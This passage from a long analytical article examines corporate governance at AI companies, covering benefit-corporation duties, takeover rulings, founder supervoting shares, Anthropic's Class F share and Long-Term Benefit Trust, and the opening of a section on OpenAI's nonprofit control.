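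For a single delay, then, the forms differ mainly in the reasons directors can give. This helps somewhat in a boardroom, because nobody can end the discussion by claiming that the law requires profit to come first. A company can also bind its directors more tightly through its own charter. In October 2025, the charter of OpenAI's for-profit company required the board to consider only the mission, not shareholders' interests, on safety and security questions.

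### A takeover bid under both forms

The legal form matters more when someone offers to buy the company. Gadinis, the Berkeley law professor, uses Twitter as his example. In April 2022 Musk offered $54.20 a share, or about $44 billion. Twitter's directors adopted a poison pill and then agreed to sell. When Musk tried to withdraw, they sued to make him complete the purchase.

Twitter was an ordinary corporation. Once its board had chosen to sell for cash, the Revlon rule required it to seek the best price, whatever the directors thought Musk would do to the platform. The directors of a public benefit corporation could have weighed the effects on users and taken a lower offer from a buyer they trusted more. But the rule doesn't fully explain the sale, because an ordinary board can usually decline to sell. Twitter's directors accepted an offer well above the market price, which many boards would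 have found hard to refuse.

Anthropic's directors could turn down the highest bidder for the company on safety grounds, for example if that bidder planned to cut back safety testing. They might also have time to resist a hostile bid after most of the co-founders have left, because the board will then divide into three groups serving three-year terms. A bidder who won one annual election would replace only about a third of the directors.

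This freedom can also help investors who take control cheaply, as the dispute behind Cook's ruling showed. MPower Financing, a public benefit corporation that lends to international students, had to hold at least $17 million in cash by 31 January 2025 under its debt terms. The day before the deadline, two lenders that already owned a quarter of its shares offered $20 million and asked for the right to turn nearly $109 million of debt into stock, which would raise their holding to about 85%. Under the final terms, they would pay $2.25 a share, while investors had paid $15.50 in 2021.

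Holders of more than half the shares objected and asked for a vote, which the chief executive and the company's lawyer had also recommended. A committee of three independent directors approved the deal without a vote, and the lenders gained seven board seats and a veto over hiring and firing managers. Shareholders with nearly 30% of the stock sued, and Cook dismissed the case on 29 July 2026.

He held that directors of a public benefit corporation have no duty to seek only the best price, since they must balance other interests. The shareholders had also accused the lenders of helping the directors breach their duties, but that claim failed because the statute treated the directors' duties as met. Lenders who press a benefit corporation's board into a deal may therefore be safer from this kind of claim than lenders to an ordinary company, although shareholders can still sue them over their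 own misconduct.

### Does the form constrain directors?

Lawyers disagree about how much the balance binds a board. Wachtell Lipton (2026), a law firm that advises companies on takeovers, wrote after the ruling that directors "can and must" balance the three interests. The wording of the statute supports "must". But only shareholders can enforce the duty, and directors can usually neglect it without paying damages, so in practice it works more like permission.

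In academic work from 2014 that Cook discussed, writers disagreed more narrowly about the courts' role in a sale. Leo Strine, a former chief justice of Delaware, thought that the statute removed the Revlon rule and that the business judgment rule would protect directors who balanced competing interests in good faith. Frederick Alexander and his co-authors thought judges might still ask whether a board had made reasonable efforts to get the most total value from a sale, but be more lenient about how it divided that value between shareholders and the public. Cook left open whether courts should test if the balancing itself was reasonable.

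No court is known to have forced a public benefit corporation to give its public purpose more weight. *Delaware Court of Chancery Issues First Decision Addressing Public Benefit Corporations*, by Simmerman, Greecher and Griffin-Stanco, found no earlier case directly on directors' duties in such a corporation. The MPower shareholders complained about the price of their stock. Their complaint did not argue that the committee had failed to balance anything. They raised that argument later, which was too late, and they had not used their right to inspect company records.

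Gibson Dunn expects a better-prepared complaint to be harder to dismiss, and advises boards to keep a record of how they considered each interest. An Anthropic shareholder who obtained the board's minutes and found that directors had never discussed a model's dangers would have a stronger case than MPower's investors did. Even then, a court might order the board to reconsider without making any director pay damages.

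## Founder control through special voting shares

Judges give directors wide discretion, so who elects the directors matters a great deal. Founders who sell most of their company can still elect its directors if their shares carry extra votes. Anthropic's co-founders do this through Founder LLC's single Class F share, and founders at Meta, SpaceX and Alphabet have voting majorities through older share structures.

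### How unequal votes work

In a typical dual-class company, the public buys shares with one vote each and the founder keeps shares with ten. Both kinds earn the same profit per share. Suppose a founder owns 15 of a company's 100 shares. She has 150 votes and everyone else has 85, so she controls about 64% of the vote but receives 15% of the profits. The gap between those two percentages, here about 49 points, is called the voting wedge. She could sell shares until she owned a little over 9% of the company and still outvote everyone else.

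Investors worry about the wedge between a founder's voting power and her economic stake because it lets her make expensive mistakes mostly with other people's money. If a founder with 15% of the equity and a majority of the votes wastes $100 million, she loses $15 million and nobody can overrule her. But the wedge also makes caution cheaper for her, because the other shareholders bear 85% of the lost profit if she holds back a product she thinks is dangerous.

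### The founder's vision and how it ages

Goshen and Hamdani (2016) defended founder control in an influential paper, *Corporate Control and Idiosyncratic Vision*. They use "idiosyncratic vision" to mean the part of a founder's plan that she believes will earn unusually high returns but can't prove to investors. Investors who don't understand the plan may stop it too early, even if they act in good faith. Control lets the founder continue until the plan has had a fair chance, and if she is right, all shareholders profit in proportion to their holdings.

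The backers of Henry Ford's first car company wanted something to sell, while he wanted to keep improving the design, and the company closed. An AI chief executive who wants three more months of testing could face a similar argument, and might find it harder to win because publishing the most alarming test results could help attackers.

However, the theory fits safety decisions imperfectly, because it depends on investors eventually sharing in the gains if the founder is right. If a delay prevents an attack on hospitals, most of the benefit goes to people who own no shares in the company. Goshen and Hamdani's argument therefore supports founder control better when a founder makes a long-term commercial bet than when a founder permanently gives up profit.

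Bebchuk and Kastiel (2017), in *The Untenable Case for Perpetual Dual-Class Stock*, object mainly to how long founders keep control. A founder who was the best person to run a company when it listed may not be the best twenty years later, when the market has changed. Founders also tend to sell shares over time while keeping their votes, so they bear less of the cost of bad decisions. They have little reason to give up control even when doing so would make the company more valuable, because they would lose all the advantages of control and receive only a small part of the gain.

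Bebchuk and Kastiel cite Sumner Redstone as a cautionary case. He had about 80% of the votes at the media company Viacom with roughly 10% of its equity. In 2016, when he was in his nineties, a court heard claims that he was no longer mentally competent, and Viacom's public shareholders could not settle the matter by vote. Bebchuk and Kastiel propose a sunset, a provision that ends special voting rights after a set time or event. Theirs would take effect after a period such as ten or fifteen years, unless shareholders unconnected to the controller voted to extend the rights.

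Studies of share prices give some support to critics of special voting shares. Cremers, Lauterbach and Pajuste (2018), in *The Life-Cycle of Dual Class Firm Valuation*, compared American dual-class companies with similar companies that had one class of share. The dual-class companies were worth more on average when they listed, but the advantage disappeared within six to nine years. Robert Jackson, then a commissioner of the SEC, reported in 2018 that, seven or more years after listing, companies with permanent dual-class shares traded at a discount to those whose dual-class structures were set to expire. In *Extreme Governance* (2010), Gompers, Ishii and Metrick found that company value rose with insiders' share of the profits and fell with their share of the votes.

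These results are averages, and some companies under founder control, such as Meta and Alphabet, became enormously valuable. A founder whose company is in great demand among investors can insist on extra votes, so the early premium may reflect that demand rather than the share structure. The studies also measure shareholders' gains and losses, which are weak evidence of whether a company was careful with a dangerous product.

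### One controller or two

The figures below for Meta and Alphabet come from their 2025 proxy statements, which companies send to shareholders before annual meetings. The profit shares for these two companies are estimated from the founders' holdings. The SpaceX figures are widely reported ones from before its listing, and the merger with xAI and the sale of new shares will have changed them. However, The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’* reported that the listing concentrated power with Musk.

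| Company | Controller | Share of votes | Share of profits | Voting wedge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | Mark Zuckerberg | About 61% | About 14% | 47 points |
| SpaceX | Elon Musk | About 79% before listing | About 42% before listing | 37 points |
| Alphabet | Larry Page and Sergey Brin together | About 52% | About 12% | 40 points |

Zuckerberg and Musk are also chief executives of the companies they control. Their boards can formally dismiss them, but each has enough votes to replace the directors afterwards. At Alphabet, neither Page nor Brin has a majority alone, so if they disagreed, the other shareholders would decide between them. Alphabet's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, has very few votes. If he wanted to delay a model, he would need the founders as well as the board to tolerate it.

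Founder control protects bold and reckless plans as much as careful ones. In October 2022 the investment firm Altimeter asked Meta to cap its spending on virtual worlds at $5 billion a year. Meta's Reality Labs division, which does most of this work, lost about $13.7 billion that year and $16.1 billion the next. Zuckerberg's control let him pursue a long-term plan that few of his investors supported.

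Shareholders wanted more caution on children's safety than Zuckerberg did. For years, Meta resisted activists who raised the issue at its annual meetings, and in August 2026 it agreed to pay up to $18 billion to resolve concerns about it, according to The Straits Times. Outside shareholders could bring proposals but could not pass them against Zuckerberg's votes.

A founder with voting control can also change direction. In March 2023 Musk signed an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful AI systems, and he incorporated xAI the same month. A majority of the votes would have let him pursue either course, so outsiders can predict almost nothing about what a founder will do on safety from voting control alone.

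### Anthropic's five classes of share

Anthropic's founders had no extra votes for most of the company's history. In August 2026, The Information's *Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power for Founders as it Readies for Mega-IPO* reported that the company was preparing to give them extra votes to help protect its leaders from outside shareholders. In September, Anthropic asked its shareholders to approve the plan, according to The Information's *Anthropic Seeks Palantir-Style Voting Control for Seven Co-Founders Ahead of IPO*.

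The final design has five classes of common stock, which NDTV Profit and Financial Express described from the company's filings.

| Class | Who holds it | Votes | Claim on profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors, founders and other ordinary shareholders | One per share | Yes |
| N | Mainly strategic investors, such as Amazon and Google | None on general matters, unless the law requires a vote | Yes |
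| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Only on certain limited matters | No |
| F | Founder LLC, which holds the only share | 50.1% on general shareholder matters | No |
| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust, which holds the only share | Elects and removes a majority of directors | No |

A Class N share generally becomes a Class A share when its holder transfers it to an unrelated buyer. If Amazon sold its 14.6% of Anthropic's stock to pension funds, those funds could vote, but only as part of the 49.9% of the vote that belongs to Class A. The charter adjusts the weight of the Class F share to 50.1% at each vote, according to Libnanews' *Anthropic*. Issuing new shares doesn't dilute the Class F share's voting power either.

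Palantir, a data analysis company, has a similar adjustable share for its three founders, but it generally raises their combined vote to just under 50%. Anthropic's founders get 50.1%, not counting the votes on their own Class A shares. Anthropic's prospectus said this structure has no direct precedent among public companies, according to UA.News' *Anthropic founders to hold 50.1% of voting rights*.

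Separating votes from ownership would let Zuckerberg give away his shares, as he has promised, without gradually losing control. In 2016 Facebook, as Meta was then called, proposed issuing non-voting shares so that he could keep his majority. Investors sued, and the company dropped the plan the following year. A new Meta plan to preserve his control drew a legal challenge in Delaware in late October 2026, according to The Legal 500's *The Growth Equity Docket, No. 7* (2026). Cloudflare's founders are in the same court because they tried to add special votes seven years after their company listed.

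Anthropic added its founder share before selling any stock to the public, so new shareholders could read about it before deciding what price to pay. Some existing investors, however, lost influence. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026) reports that before the listing, common shareholders elected two directors, Dario and Daniela Amodei, and holders of voting preferred stock elected a third, the investor Yasmin Razavi. The Class A and Class F shares now elect these three directors together, so Founder LLC can choose them. It could keep Dario Amodei on the board even if the directors dismissed him as chief executive.

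### When the founders disagree

Each member of Founder LLC has one vote and a majority normally decides, so any four of the seven can direct the Class F share, as Protos' *Anthropic IPO Live* pointed out. The Amodei siblings would need two of the other five members to form a majority. Some decisions require more than a simple majority. Benjamin Mann, who is often called a co-founder and has worked at Anthropic since January 2021, is not a member and has no vote.

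If the members can't reach a majority, Founder LLC generally casts its votes in the same proportions as the Class A shareholders, subject to a quorum. For example, if one founder has left and the remaining six split evenly on a shareholder proposal that 70% of the Class A votes oppose, 70% of the Class F votes also go against it, and it fails. The Class A shareholders then decide the result, and the founders influence it only through their own Class A stock. A tie is impossible when all seven members vote yes or no, so this rule will probably matter little until someone leaves or abstains.

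This gives shareholders a protection against one-man rule that Meta's shareholders don't have. Its value depends on how independent the founders are of one another. The Straits Times noted that the seven had stayed together through five years of building the company, and that some had known each other for more than a decade. Two are siblings. People with so much shared history may question each other more frankly than a hired board would, but outsiders can't see whether they do.

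### Working the votes

Let *s* be the fraction of voting Class A shares that the founders own. If they all vote together, their total is

50.1% + (49.9% × *s*).

Financial Express reported that each founder would own about 3.2% of Class A after the offering, counting options and other stock awards. With seven founders, *s* is about 22.4% and their combined vote is about 61.3%. The other rows in the table are hypothetical. They show what would happen if the founders' Class A holding fell to 12%, for instance after they sold shares and the company issued new ones, or if the founders gave away 80% of what they owned.

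| Situation | Founders' share of Class A (*s*) | Founders' total vote |
|---|---|---|
| After the offering | 22.4% | 61.3% |
| The same holding after giving away 80% | 4.5% | 52.3% |
| Illustration: holding falls to 12% | 12% | 56.1% |
| Illustration: 12% holding after giving away 80% | 2.4% | 51.3% |
| Founders own no Class A shares | 0% | 50.1% |

The total assumes that the founders agree, because each can vote their own Class A shares however they like. Suppose four founders favour a merger and three oppose it. The four decide how the Class F share votes and add about 1.6% each from their own holdings, which gives them 56.5% of the vote. The other three would lose even if every outside shareholder voted with them.

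The founders' share of profits is much smaller than their share of votes. Amazon and Google together own about 28% of Anthropic's stock. If all of it is Class N, Class A makes up at most 72% of the company, and the founders' part of that is no more than about 16%. The gap between their share of votes and their share of profits is then at least 45 points, about the same as Zuckerberg's.

The founders' pledge to give 80% of their Anthropic equity to charity would further widen the gap between their ownership and their voting power. Afterwards they would own at most about 3% of the company and still win every general vote on which they agreed. Founders who have given away most of their shares gain less from rushing out a model, which should help them put safety first, as Anthropic's defenders can fairly point out. They also lose less if they run the company badly, which would worry Bebchuk and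 Kastiel.

Founders can give away shares and still keep the votes. Dario Amodei's total holding includes about 4.6 million shares that belong to donor-advised funds, which are charitable accounts. He can still vote these shares under proxies that the funds can't revoke. They make up only 2% of his holding, but if the founders made the rest of their gifts the same way, their combined vote would stay near 61%.

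### How the special vote ends

The Legal 500 reported that the Class F share has no fixed expiry date. A founder can lose membership of Founder LLC by leaving Anthropic, dying or selling too many shares, and the company's rules also allow removal for "cause". Gifts under the pledge presumably don't count towards the limit on sales, since otherwise the founders would lose their votes by fulfilling it.

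The sunset of the special vote begins once there have been fewer than three eligible founders for 90 consecutive days. After a 450-day transition, Anthropic takes back the Class F share without paying for it. The whole process takes about a year and a half, but other events, such as the dissolution of Founder LLC, can end the special vote sooner. The draft Reuters saw in September also counted founders' successors, so replacements could keep the arrangement going after some of the original seven had left.

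Most of the founders are in their thirties or forties, and the rules would allow three of them to stay for another thirty years. Control would become more concentrated as others left. Once Founder LLC had only three members, two would be a majority and could direct more than half the votes indefinitely. During the final transition, one or two people might apparently direct those votes. The design therefore protects best against one person's bad judgement in its first years, when all seven founders are present. It would protect less well later, when Bebchuk and Kastiel would expect founders' judgement to be worse.

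After the share is gone, Class A shareholders will decide general matters, and the trust will keep its right to elect directors if its own share is still in place. The board will also move to staggered three-year terms. Large American companies have mostly switched to annual elections this century, as KSL noted, which has made them more responsive to shareholders. Anthropic's public investors would gain voting power when the founders' control ended, but could vote on a given board seat only once every three years.

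### Stewardship or a power grab?

Anthropic justified the founders' votes by calling the seven "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission". It can point to a few costly decisions as support. In the draft filing, it said it had chosen not to build image and video generators, which would have sold well, so it could use its computing capacity for research and safety. It also restricted access to Mythos Preview. But it made these choices before the Class F share existed, so they are better evidence of the founders' intentions than of their need for extra votes.

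Critics say the small group of founders has made itself almost impossible to remove. Protos complained that public shareholders must take the founders' stewardship on faith. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) expected the founders to largely run the company indefinitely through the Class F share, and noted that they and employees together could overrule the trust.

The order in which Anthropic added its defences lends this complaint some support. The Legal 500 compared seven drafts of the registration statement and found no founder share in the first. In that draft, the main protection for the mission was the trust's right to elect a majority of the board, which already kept impatient investors from taking over. A hostile buyer who acquired every Class A share could have filled only three of the seven board seats.

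Directors chosen by the trust could also have blocked a merger or charter change on their own, since both need the board's approval. The Class F share adds some protection against outsiders, who might otherwise elect three hostile directors or rewrite the bylaws without the board's consent. Its larger effect is probably to constrain the board, because the founders can now stop the directors from selling Anthropic or changing its charter.

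The Class F share gives the founders a lot of new power, even though the company already had a trust to protect its mission. The arrangement isn't necessarily selfish, because the share pays the founders nothing and trustees can make mistakes too. If trustees chose directors who cared mainly about profit, the founders could stop those directors from selling the company to a careless rival. But the founders could also become careless themselves and use the same veto to block a sale to a safer company.

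The sunset clause that Bebchuk and Kastiel recommend would suit Anthropic badly, because shareholders who profit from fast growth would decide whether founders who say they may slow it down keep their special votes. Anthropic could instead have let the trustees, who have no financial stake, decide every ten years whether the founders were still good stewards and should keep those votes.

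## A trust that elects directors: Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

The trustees of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust help decide who supervises the company's founders, but have no control over the founders' special votes. The trust elects four of the company's seven directors, although it needs a board committee's consent for one of the four. Trustees who think those directors are ignoring a serious danger can replace them. The trustees can't stop a release or dismiss Dario Amodei themselves, and the seven founders could abolish the trust if they all agreed and enough other shareholders joined them.

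### What the founders wanted

In 2021, the year it was founded, Anthropic wrote a "Long-Term Benefit Committee" into the documents for its first investment round, but the committee was not due to elect a director until 2023. Anthropic used the intervening time to look for weaknesses in the design with outside lawyers, and then turned the committee into a trust.

Anthropic's announcement that September, *The Long-Term Benefit Trust*, started from externalities, the harms or benefits that a deal brings to people who took no part in it. A business that buys access to Claude can bargain over the price or go elsewhere, but someone whose hospital is hacked with Claude's help never had that chance. The directors of an ordinary company have little reason to think about such people, and those of a public benefit corporation may consider them but don't answer to them.

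Anthropic therefore created what it called "a different kind of stockholder", one that can hire and fire directors but has no stake in the profits. It expected the trustees to stay out of ordinary commercial decisions and focus on extreme events. They could, for example, give the company's leaders an incentive to test future models for catastrophic risks before trying to be first to market. Vox's *The $1 billion gamble to ensure AI doesn’t destroy humanity* had reported in July 2023 that the founders were giving up control of their board to outside experts, but this turned out to be only partly true.

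The founders also wanted a structure that investors would accept. Two months after the announcement, OpenAI's directors fired Sam Altman, and Anthropic's investors and customers spent the weekend asking Brian Israel, its general counsel, whether the same could happen there. He told them it could not. According to TIME's *How Anthropic Designed Itself to Avoid OpenAI’s Mistakes*, one of his reasons was that directors chosen by the trust still owe duties to shareholders, whereas OpenAI's directors did not. TIME concluded that the trust's directors probably could not do anything as drastic as firing a chief executive the way OpenAI's board did.

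Legally, this seems too strong. Delaware's benefit statute would probably protect directors who weighed shareholders' losses and then dismissed a chief executive over safety. Staff and investors would be the bigger obstacle, as they were for OpenAI's directors.

### From one seat to four

In *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*, the trust's lawyers, Morley, Berger and Simmerman (2023), wrote that the Class T share would let the trust elect one of five directors at first, then two, then three, as time passed or Anthropic reached fundraising targets. Anthropic promised that the trust would elect a majority within four years in any case. It preferred to go slowly because the design was untested and it thought a young company worked best with few people to consult.

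Anthropic raised money faster than planned and had passed the fundraising targets by May 2024. The trust was then due to get its second board seat that July and its third in November, a little over a year after the announcement. The board had grown to seven members by the time of the listing.

The trustees elected their first director, Jay Kreps, the chief executive of the data company Confluent, in May 2024, at least eight months after they were first able to. Around the same time, critics on internet forums noted that another board seat was empty and that two of the five trustees had left without being replaced. Vacancies like these help management because they leave fewer people to object to its decisions.

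News reports differ on how many board seats the trust has. NPR reports four and says the founders effectively control the other three. Ortutay reports three, plus the right to nominate a seventh director, who needs the consent of a committee that the founders are expected to control.

The two counts are consistent. Under the prospectus, the trust elects and removes the Class T directors, who hold a majority of the authorised seats, according to NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* A majority of seven is at least four. But a close reading of the filing in the newsletter thezvi calls one of these seats "trickier" than the others. So four seats belong to the trust, and it can fill three of them alone.

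In a serious dispute, the three directors whom the trust can choose freely would face three whom the founders can choose, and the seventh would decide. Someone acceptable to both sides may be the best person to settle an argument, but the trustees can't count on that vote. If they removed the seventh director, they would need the committee's consent for a successor, and the board could be tied three to three in the meantime. A tied board can't order management to delay a model or approve a merger, so the trust is better placed to block big corporate changes than to force extra caution about a product.

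It is clearer who the directors are than which seats they hold. The Amodei siblings and Razavi hold the three seats that shareholders fill. Anthropic announced that the trust had appointed Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of the drug company Novartis. According to a Reuters report in The Standard, Narasimhan and Chris Liddell, a former Trump White House official, make up the board's safety and risk committee, and Reed Hastings, a co-founder of Netflix, is the lead independent director. If Kreps still serves, he, Narasimhan, Liddell and Hastings hold all the trust's seats.

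Because the trust can elect a majority of the board, Anthropic counts as a controlled company under Nasdaq's rules and doesn't need an independent nominating committee. It has used this exemption to put Daniela Amodei on its nominating committee. If this is also the committee whose consent the trust needs for its fourth director, a founder votes directly on that choice.

### Who the trustees are and what they can find out

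Anthropic chose the first five trustees after a year-long search. They were Neil Buddy Shah of the Clinton Health Access Initiative, who became chair; Jason Matheny of the RAND Corporation; Kanika Bahl of the charity Evidence Action; Zach Robinson of Effective Ventures US; and Paul Christiano, founder of the Alignment Research Center. Each was running an organisation, so they could have given the trust only part of their time. Christiano, the only trustee working full time on technical AI safety, resigned in spring 2024 before joining the US government's AI Safety Institute.

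By July 2026, Shah was the only one of the original five trustees left. Richard Fontaine, a national security specialist, and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former justice of California's Supreme Court, had joined him. Ben Bernanke, the former chair of the Federal Reserve, became the fourth trustee that month, and Asianet Newsable's *Ben Bernanke Joins Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust* reported that a fifth would follow. In November, Financial Express said only that the trust was "intended to have" five trustees, so the fifth seat may still have been empty at the listing.

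Trustees serve one-year terms, and the sitting trustees elect their successors. They have to consult Anthropic's directors and chief executive about appointments and consider their views. Amodei can therefore argue against a candidate who would help to supervise him, but he can't veto one. The short terms let trustees drop a colleague who isn't doing the job, or one who disagrees too often.

Trustees own no Anthropic equity. When the company and its lawyers described the trust's design in 2023, neither said how much Anthropic pays the trustees. The amount would be worth knowing because a large fee could make a trustee reluctant to challenge management, although management would need the other trustees' help to take the fee away.

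On paper, the trustees have good access to information. An agreement with the company lets them request any information or resources reasonably appropriate to the trust's purpose. Morley and colleagues mention two grounds on which Anthropic can refuse: protecting customers' confidential information and avoiding expense or effort clearly out of proportion to the benefit. Neither would easily justify withholding the results of safety tests. But the trustees have to know enough to ask, and the company must give them advance notice only of actions that could significantly change the corporation or its business, which may not include an ordinary model release.

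The trustees also have legal duties. Most trusts exist for particular people, such as a child who will inherit money, and those people can go to court if the trustees misbehave. Anthropic's is a "purpose trust", which serves an aim instead. Delaware law lets the founding document name someone to enforce it, and this one names the company and groups of stockholders who have held enough stock for long enough, but nobody who represents the public.

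Some forum critics feared that this would let investors steer the trustees. One of them later reported hearing that such clauses are routine in Delaware and matter only if trustees break the rules. That is probably right, but the rules require trustees to consider profit, because the trust's purpose includes shareholders' financial interests as well as the public benefit. Shareholders might therefore have a good case against trustees who tried to stop all commercial releases, but a much weaker one if the trustees tried to stop only a single dangerous model.

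### A disagreement over a release, step by step

Suppose Anthropic plans to release a new model in three weeks, and the trustees hear that testers are worried about how much the model helps hackers. Management has seen the test results and thinks the safeguards are good enough.

The trustees would first ask for the test results. They could then tell management and the directors that they want a delay, since Anthropic describes advising the board and leadership as part of their job. Advice from a former central banker and a former judge carries some weight, and management might agree to wait. If it refused, the trustees could not order a delay, because their Class T share lets them choose directors but gives them no other power that would help here.

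So the trustees would have to persuade the board. Four of the seven directors could order a delay, or dismiss Amodei if he defied them. If the directors the trust had elected sided with management, the trustees could replace them with others who took the danger more seriously. The new directors would still have to judge the evidence for themselves, because they owe their duties to the corporation and can't simply vote as the trustees tell them. To reach four votes, they would also need the seventh director or one of the three on the founders' side.

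The times in this table are invented to show how the steps add up.

| Step | Time needed | Total so far |
|---|---|---|
| Trustees obtain and study the test results | 1 week | 1 week |
| They put their case to management and the board | 2 weeks | 3 weeks |
| They find and elect new directors | 4 weeks | 7 weeks |
| The new directors study the evidence and the board votes | 1 week | 8 weeks |

Anthropic would release the model at the end of the third week, five weeks before the vote. Trustees who kept a list of willing candidates could act much faster, perhaps within days. The trustees could also be much slower, judging by the eight months before Kreps's election, although that was not an emergency.

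A late decision would still help, though it could not undo attacks that had already happened. Customers use Claude over the internet, so a new board could order Anthropic to withdraw the model or restrict it to trusted users.

The threat of removal may matter more than removal itself, because directors who know that the trustees can replace them have a reason to listen to them early. But Hastings is a billionaire and Narasimhan runs one of the world's largest drug companies, so neither depends on Anthropic's board for money or status, and they may not mind much if they lose their seats. A removal would probably matter more to Anthropic. As a listed company, it has to disclose a director's removal within days, and investors would want to know the reason.

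Dismissing Amodei would be harder still. Even if four directors voted to dismiss him, Founder LLC could keep him on the board, and co-founders who run much of the technical work would support him. The seat that needs a committee's consent is also some reason to share Gadinis's doubt that the trustees could always remove a majority of directors.

### Changing or abolishing the trust

The founders might respond to such a fight by trying to get rid of the trust. When Anthropic set it up, the company wanted to be able to correct a bad design without making the trust easy to abolish. Its documents allowed three ways to make important changes:

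- The trustees and the stockholders could agree on them.
- The trustees and the directors could agree on them, but only until the trust gained the right to elect a majority of the board.
- A supermajority of stockholders could make them without the trustees' consent.

Anthropic called the third a "failsafe", and the required supermajority rose as the trust gained seats. The company's announcement did not give the percentages, which bothered forum critics, who pointed out that Amazon and Google might own enough stock to reach the threshold with a little help from other stockholders. Israel answered in 2024 that neither company held voting shares and that their stock would not count. Shares from an earlier round, many of which the failed cryptocurrency exchange FTX had originally bought, did not count either.

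His answer dealt with Amazon and Google, but leaving so much stock out of the vote created another problem by giving more weight to everyone else's shares, including those of founders and employees. One critic studied the company's charter documents and came to think the threshold was reasonable, though he still worried about the empty seats.

NPR reports that dissolving the trust now requires the approval of all seven co-founders and a majority vote of shareholders with voting rights. According to thezvi, the founders and employees can together overrule the trust. Both accounts can be true if employees supply the votes the founders need for a shareholder majority. Neither account suggests that the founders can reverse the trust's choice of a director while leaving the trust otherwise intact.

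Employees vote through ordinary Class A shares and through Class E shares, which add votes on certain limited matters. thezvi explains that employees' Class E holdings depend almost entirely on how much stock they have pledged to charity, so those who give their shares away don't lose their influence. Class E disappears when the founders' Class F share does.

A rough calculation shows why those extra votes might matter. The founders own about 1.70 billion Class A shares, or 22.4% of the class, which implies a total of about 7.6 billion. At the offer price of $83, the $232 billion of stock that NPR attributes to employees would be about 2.8 billion shares. If these are all Class A and don't include the founders' shares, employees have about 37% of the class, and together with the founders they have nearly 60%. If NPR's figure does include the founders, the two groups have only about 37% between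 them and would need Class E votes or support from outside investors. Unexercised options can't vote, which would lower both totals.

The calculation leaves out the Class F share. If its 50.1% counted in this vote, the founders could supply the shareholder majority without the employees. Both thezvi and the Harvard law professor Roberto Tallarita describe an alliance of founders and employees, which suggests that the Class F share does not count.

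The new rule protects the trust well from outsiders. Even if pension funds and hedge funds bought every share on the market, they could not abolish the trust without the agreement of all seven founders. The rule protects it less well from the founders, who need the support of only a majority of shareholders, whereas the old failsafe required a supermajority.

Four of the seven founders can direct the Class F share on general matters, Protos reported, but ending the trust requires all of them. A single founder who sided with the trustees could therefore save it, so in a dispute over a dangerous model, the trustees would benefit from winning over the most cautious founder. This protection may weaken if founders leave and the rule comes to require agreement only from those who remain.

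A listed company also usually needs several weeks to organise a shareholder vote. Trustees who already had replacement directors in mind could elect them before the founders could dissolve the trust. The founders would then have to dissolve it in public, during an argument about safety, and explain the decision to customers who chose Anthropic partly for its caution.

Anthropic has also planned for the possibility that the Class T share ends up with someone who does not share its mission. According to Reuters, the company's directors would still have to follow the charter's public benefit provisions. Those provisions are a weak substitute for the trust because hardly anyone can enforce them in court.

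### How good a check is it?

Employees have a financial reason to side with the founders against the trustees, as Tallarita fears. But many also joined Anthropic because of its safety promises, and some would presumably back the trustees. In 2023 OpenAI's staff sided with their chief executive against his board, but few knew why the directors had acted. Trustees who could show employees alarming test results would have a better chance of winning their support.

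Mowshowitz objects instead that the trust looks like a good governance body but not like an AI safety body. The appointments support his view. The four trustees named in July 2026 have backgrounds in global health, foreign policy, law and economics, and none is known for technical work on AI safety. The directors they and their predecessors chose are mostly business executives. Trustees without technical knowledge would have to rely on Anthropic's staff to explain whether a test result was alarming, and the staff might be the people they disagreed with.

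Anthropic's answer is that its appointees bring other relevant experience. When Cuéllar joined, Shah said that AI was becoming a decisive factor in competition between countries and that the trust needed people who understood this. When Narasimhan became a director, Daniela Amodei pointed to the more than 35 new medicines he had helped bring to patients in a heavily regulated industry. Someone with that background knows what it is like to hold back a valuable product until the evidence is good enough. This is a fair argument for having such people on the board, but a less convincing reason to have no safety researcher among the trustees, especially as the trust will become more powerful once enough founders have left.

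Other critics doubt that any company can supervise itself well enough. Daniel Colson, who directed the AI Policy Institute, told TIME in 2024 that Anthropic seemed to have structured itself well, but that governments had to set binding rules. He expected the real test to come when Anthropic ran out of money and its board had to accept a big technology company's terms to survive. Anthropic now has far more cash than it did then, so it has not faced the test in that form, although it has accepted revenue targets from Google and Broadcom.

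Anthropic called the trust an experiment in 2023 and said it was not ready to recommend the design to others. Noah Feldman, a Harvard law professor who advised on it, told TIME that even the best designs sometimes fail.

More than three years later, there is still little to judge the trust by. It is not publicly known to have removed a director or opposed a decision by management. The trustees may have agreed with every important decision, or changed some of them in private. They may also have been too busy or too poorly informed to object. Anthropic said at the outset that it expected them to step in only over extreme events, so the lack of public intervention is consistent with the trust working well or not working at all.

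## Control by a nonprofit: OpenAI

Unlike Anthropic's trust, OpenAI's nonprofit has openly challenged management. It dismissed the company's chief executive in November 2023 and had to take him back within five days. Over the next two years OpenAI tried to end the nonprofit's control, gave up the attempt and settled with two state attorneys general. The nonprofit now has less control over the business than it had in 2019, but one of its committees can stop the release of a model, which Anthropic's trustees can't do.

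### A company inside a charity

OpenAI started in 2015 as a Delaware nonprofit without shareholders. Not For Private Gain's *An Open Letter* quotes the nonprofit's purpose as ensuring that artificial general intelligence (AGI) "benefits all of humanity", rather than advancing "the private gain of any person". OpenAI defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work. Not For Private Gain, a campaign led by lawyers and a former OpenAI employee, has followed the company's legal structure closely.

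Donations did not cover the computing OpenAI needed, so in 2019 it set up a for-profit subsidiary that could take investors' money. The nonprofit's board ran this subsidiary directly, and the directors had a duty to the mission but none to maximise investors' profits. In the subsidiary's operating agreement, OpenAI warned investors that the company might never make a profit and had no obligation to, and advised them to view an investment "in the spirit of a donation".

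OpenAI also capped investors' returns. The first investors could earn up to 100 times their money, and later ones had lower caps. Someone who put in $10 million in the first round could receive at most $1 billion, and any profit above the caps belonged to the nonprofit. Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025) points out that Microsoft's licence to OpenAI's technology excluded AGI. The nonprofit could therefore have decided not to sell AGI at all.

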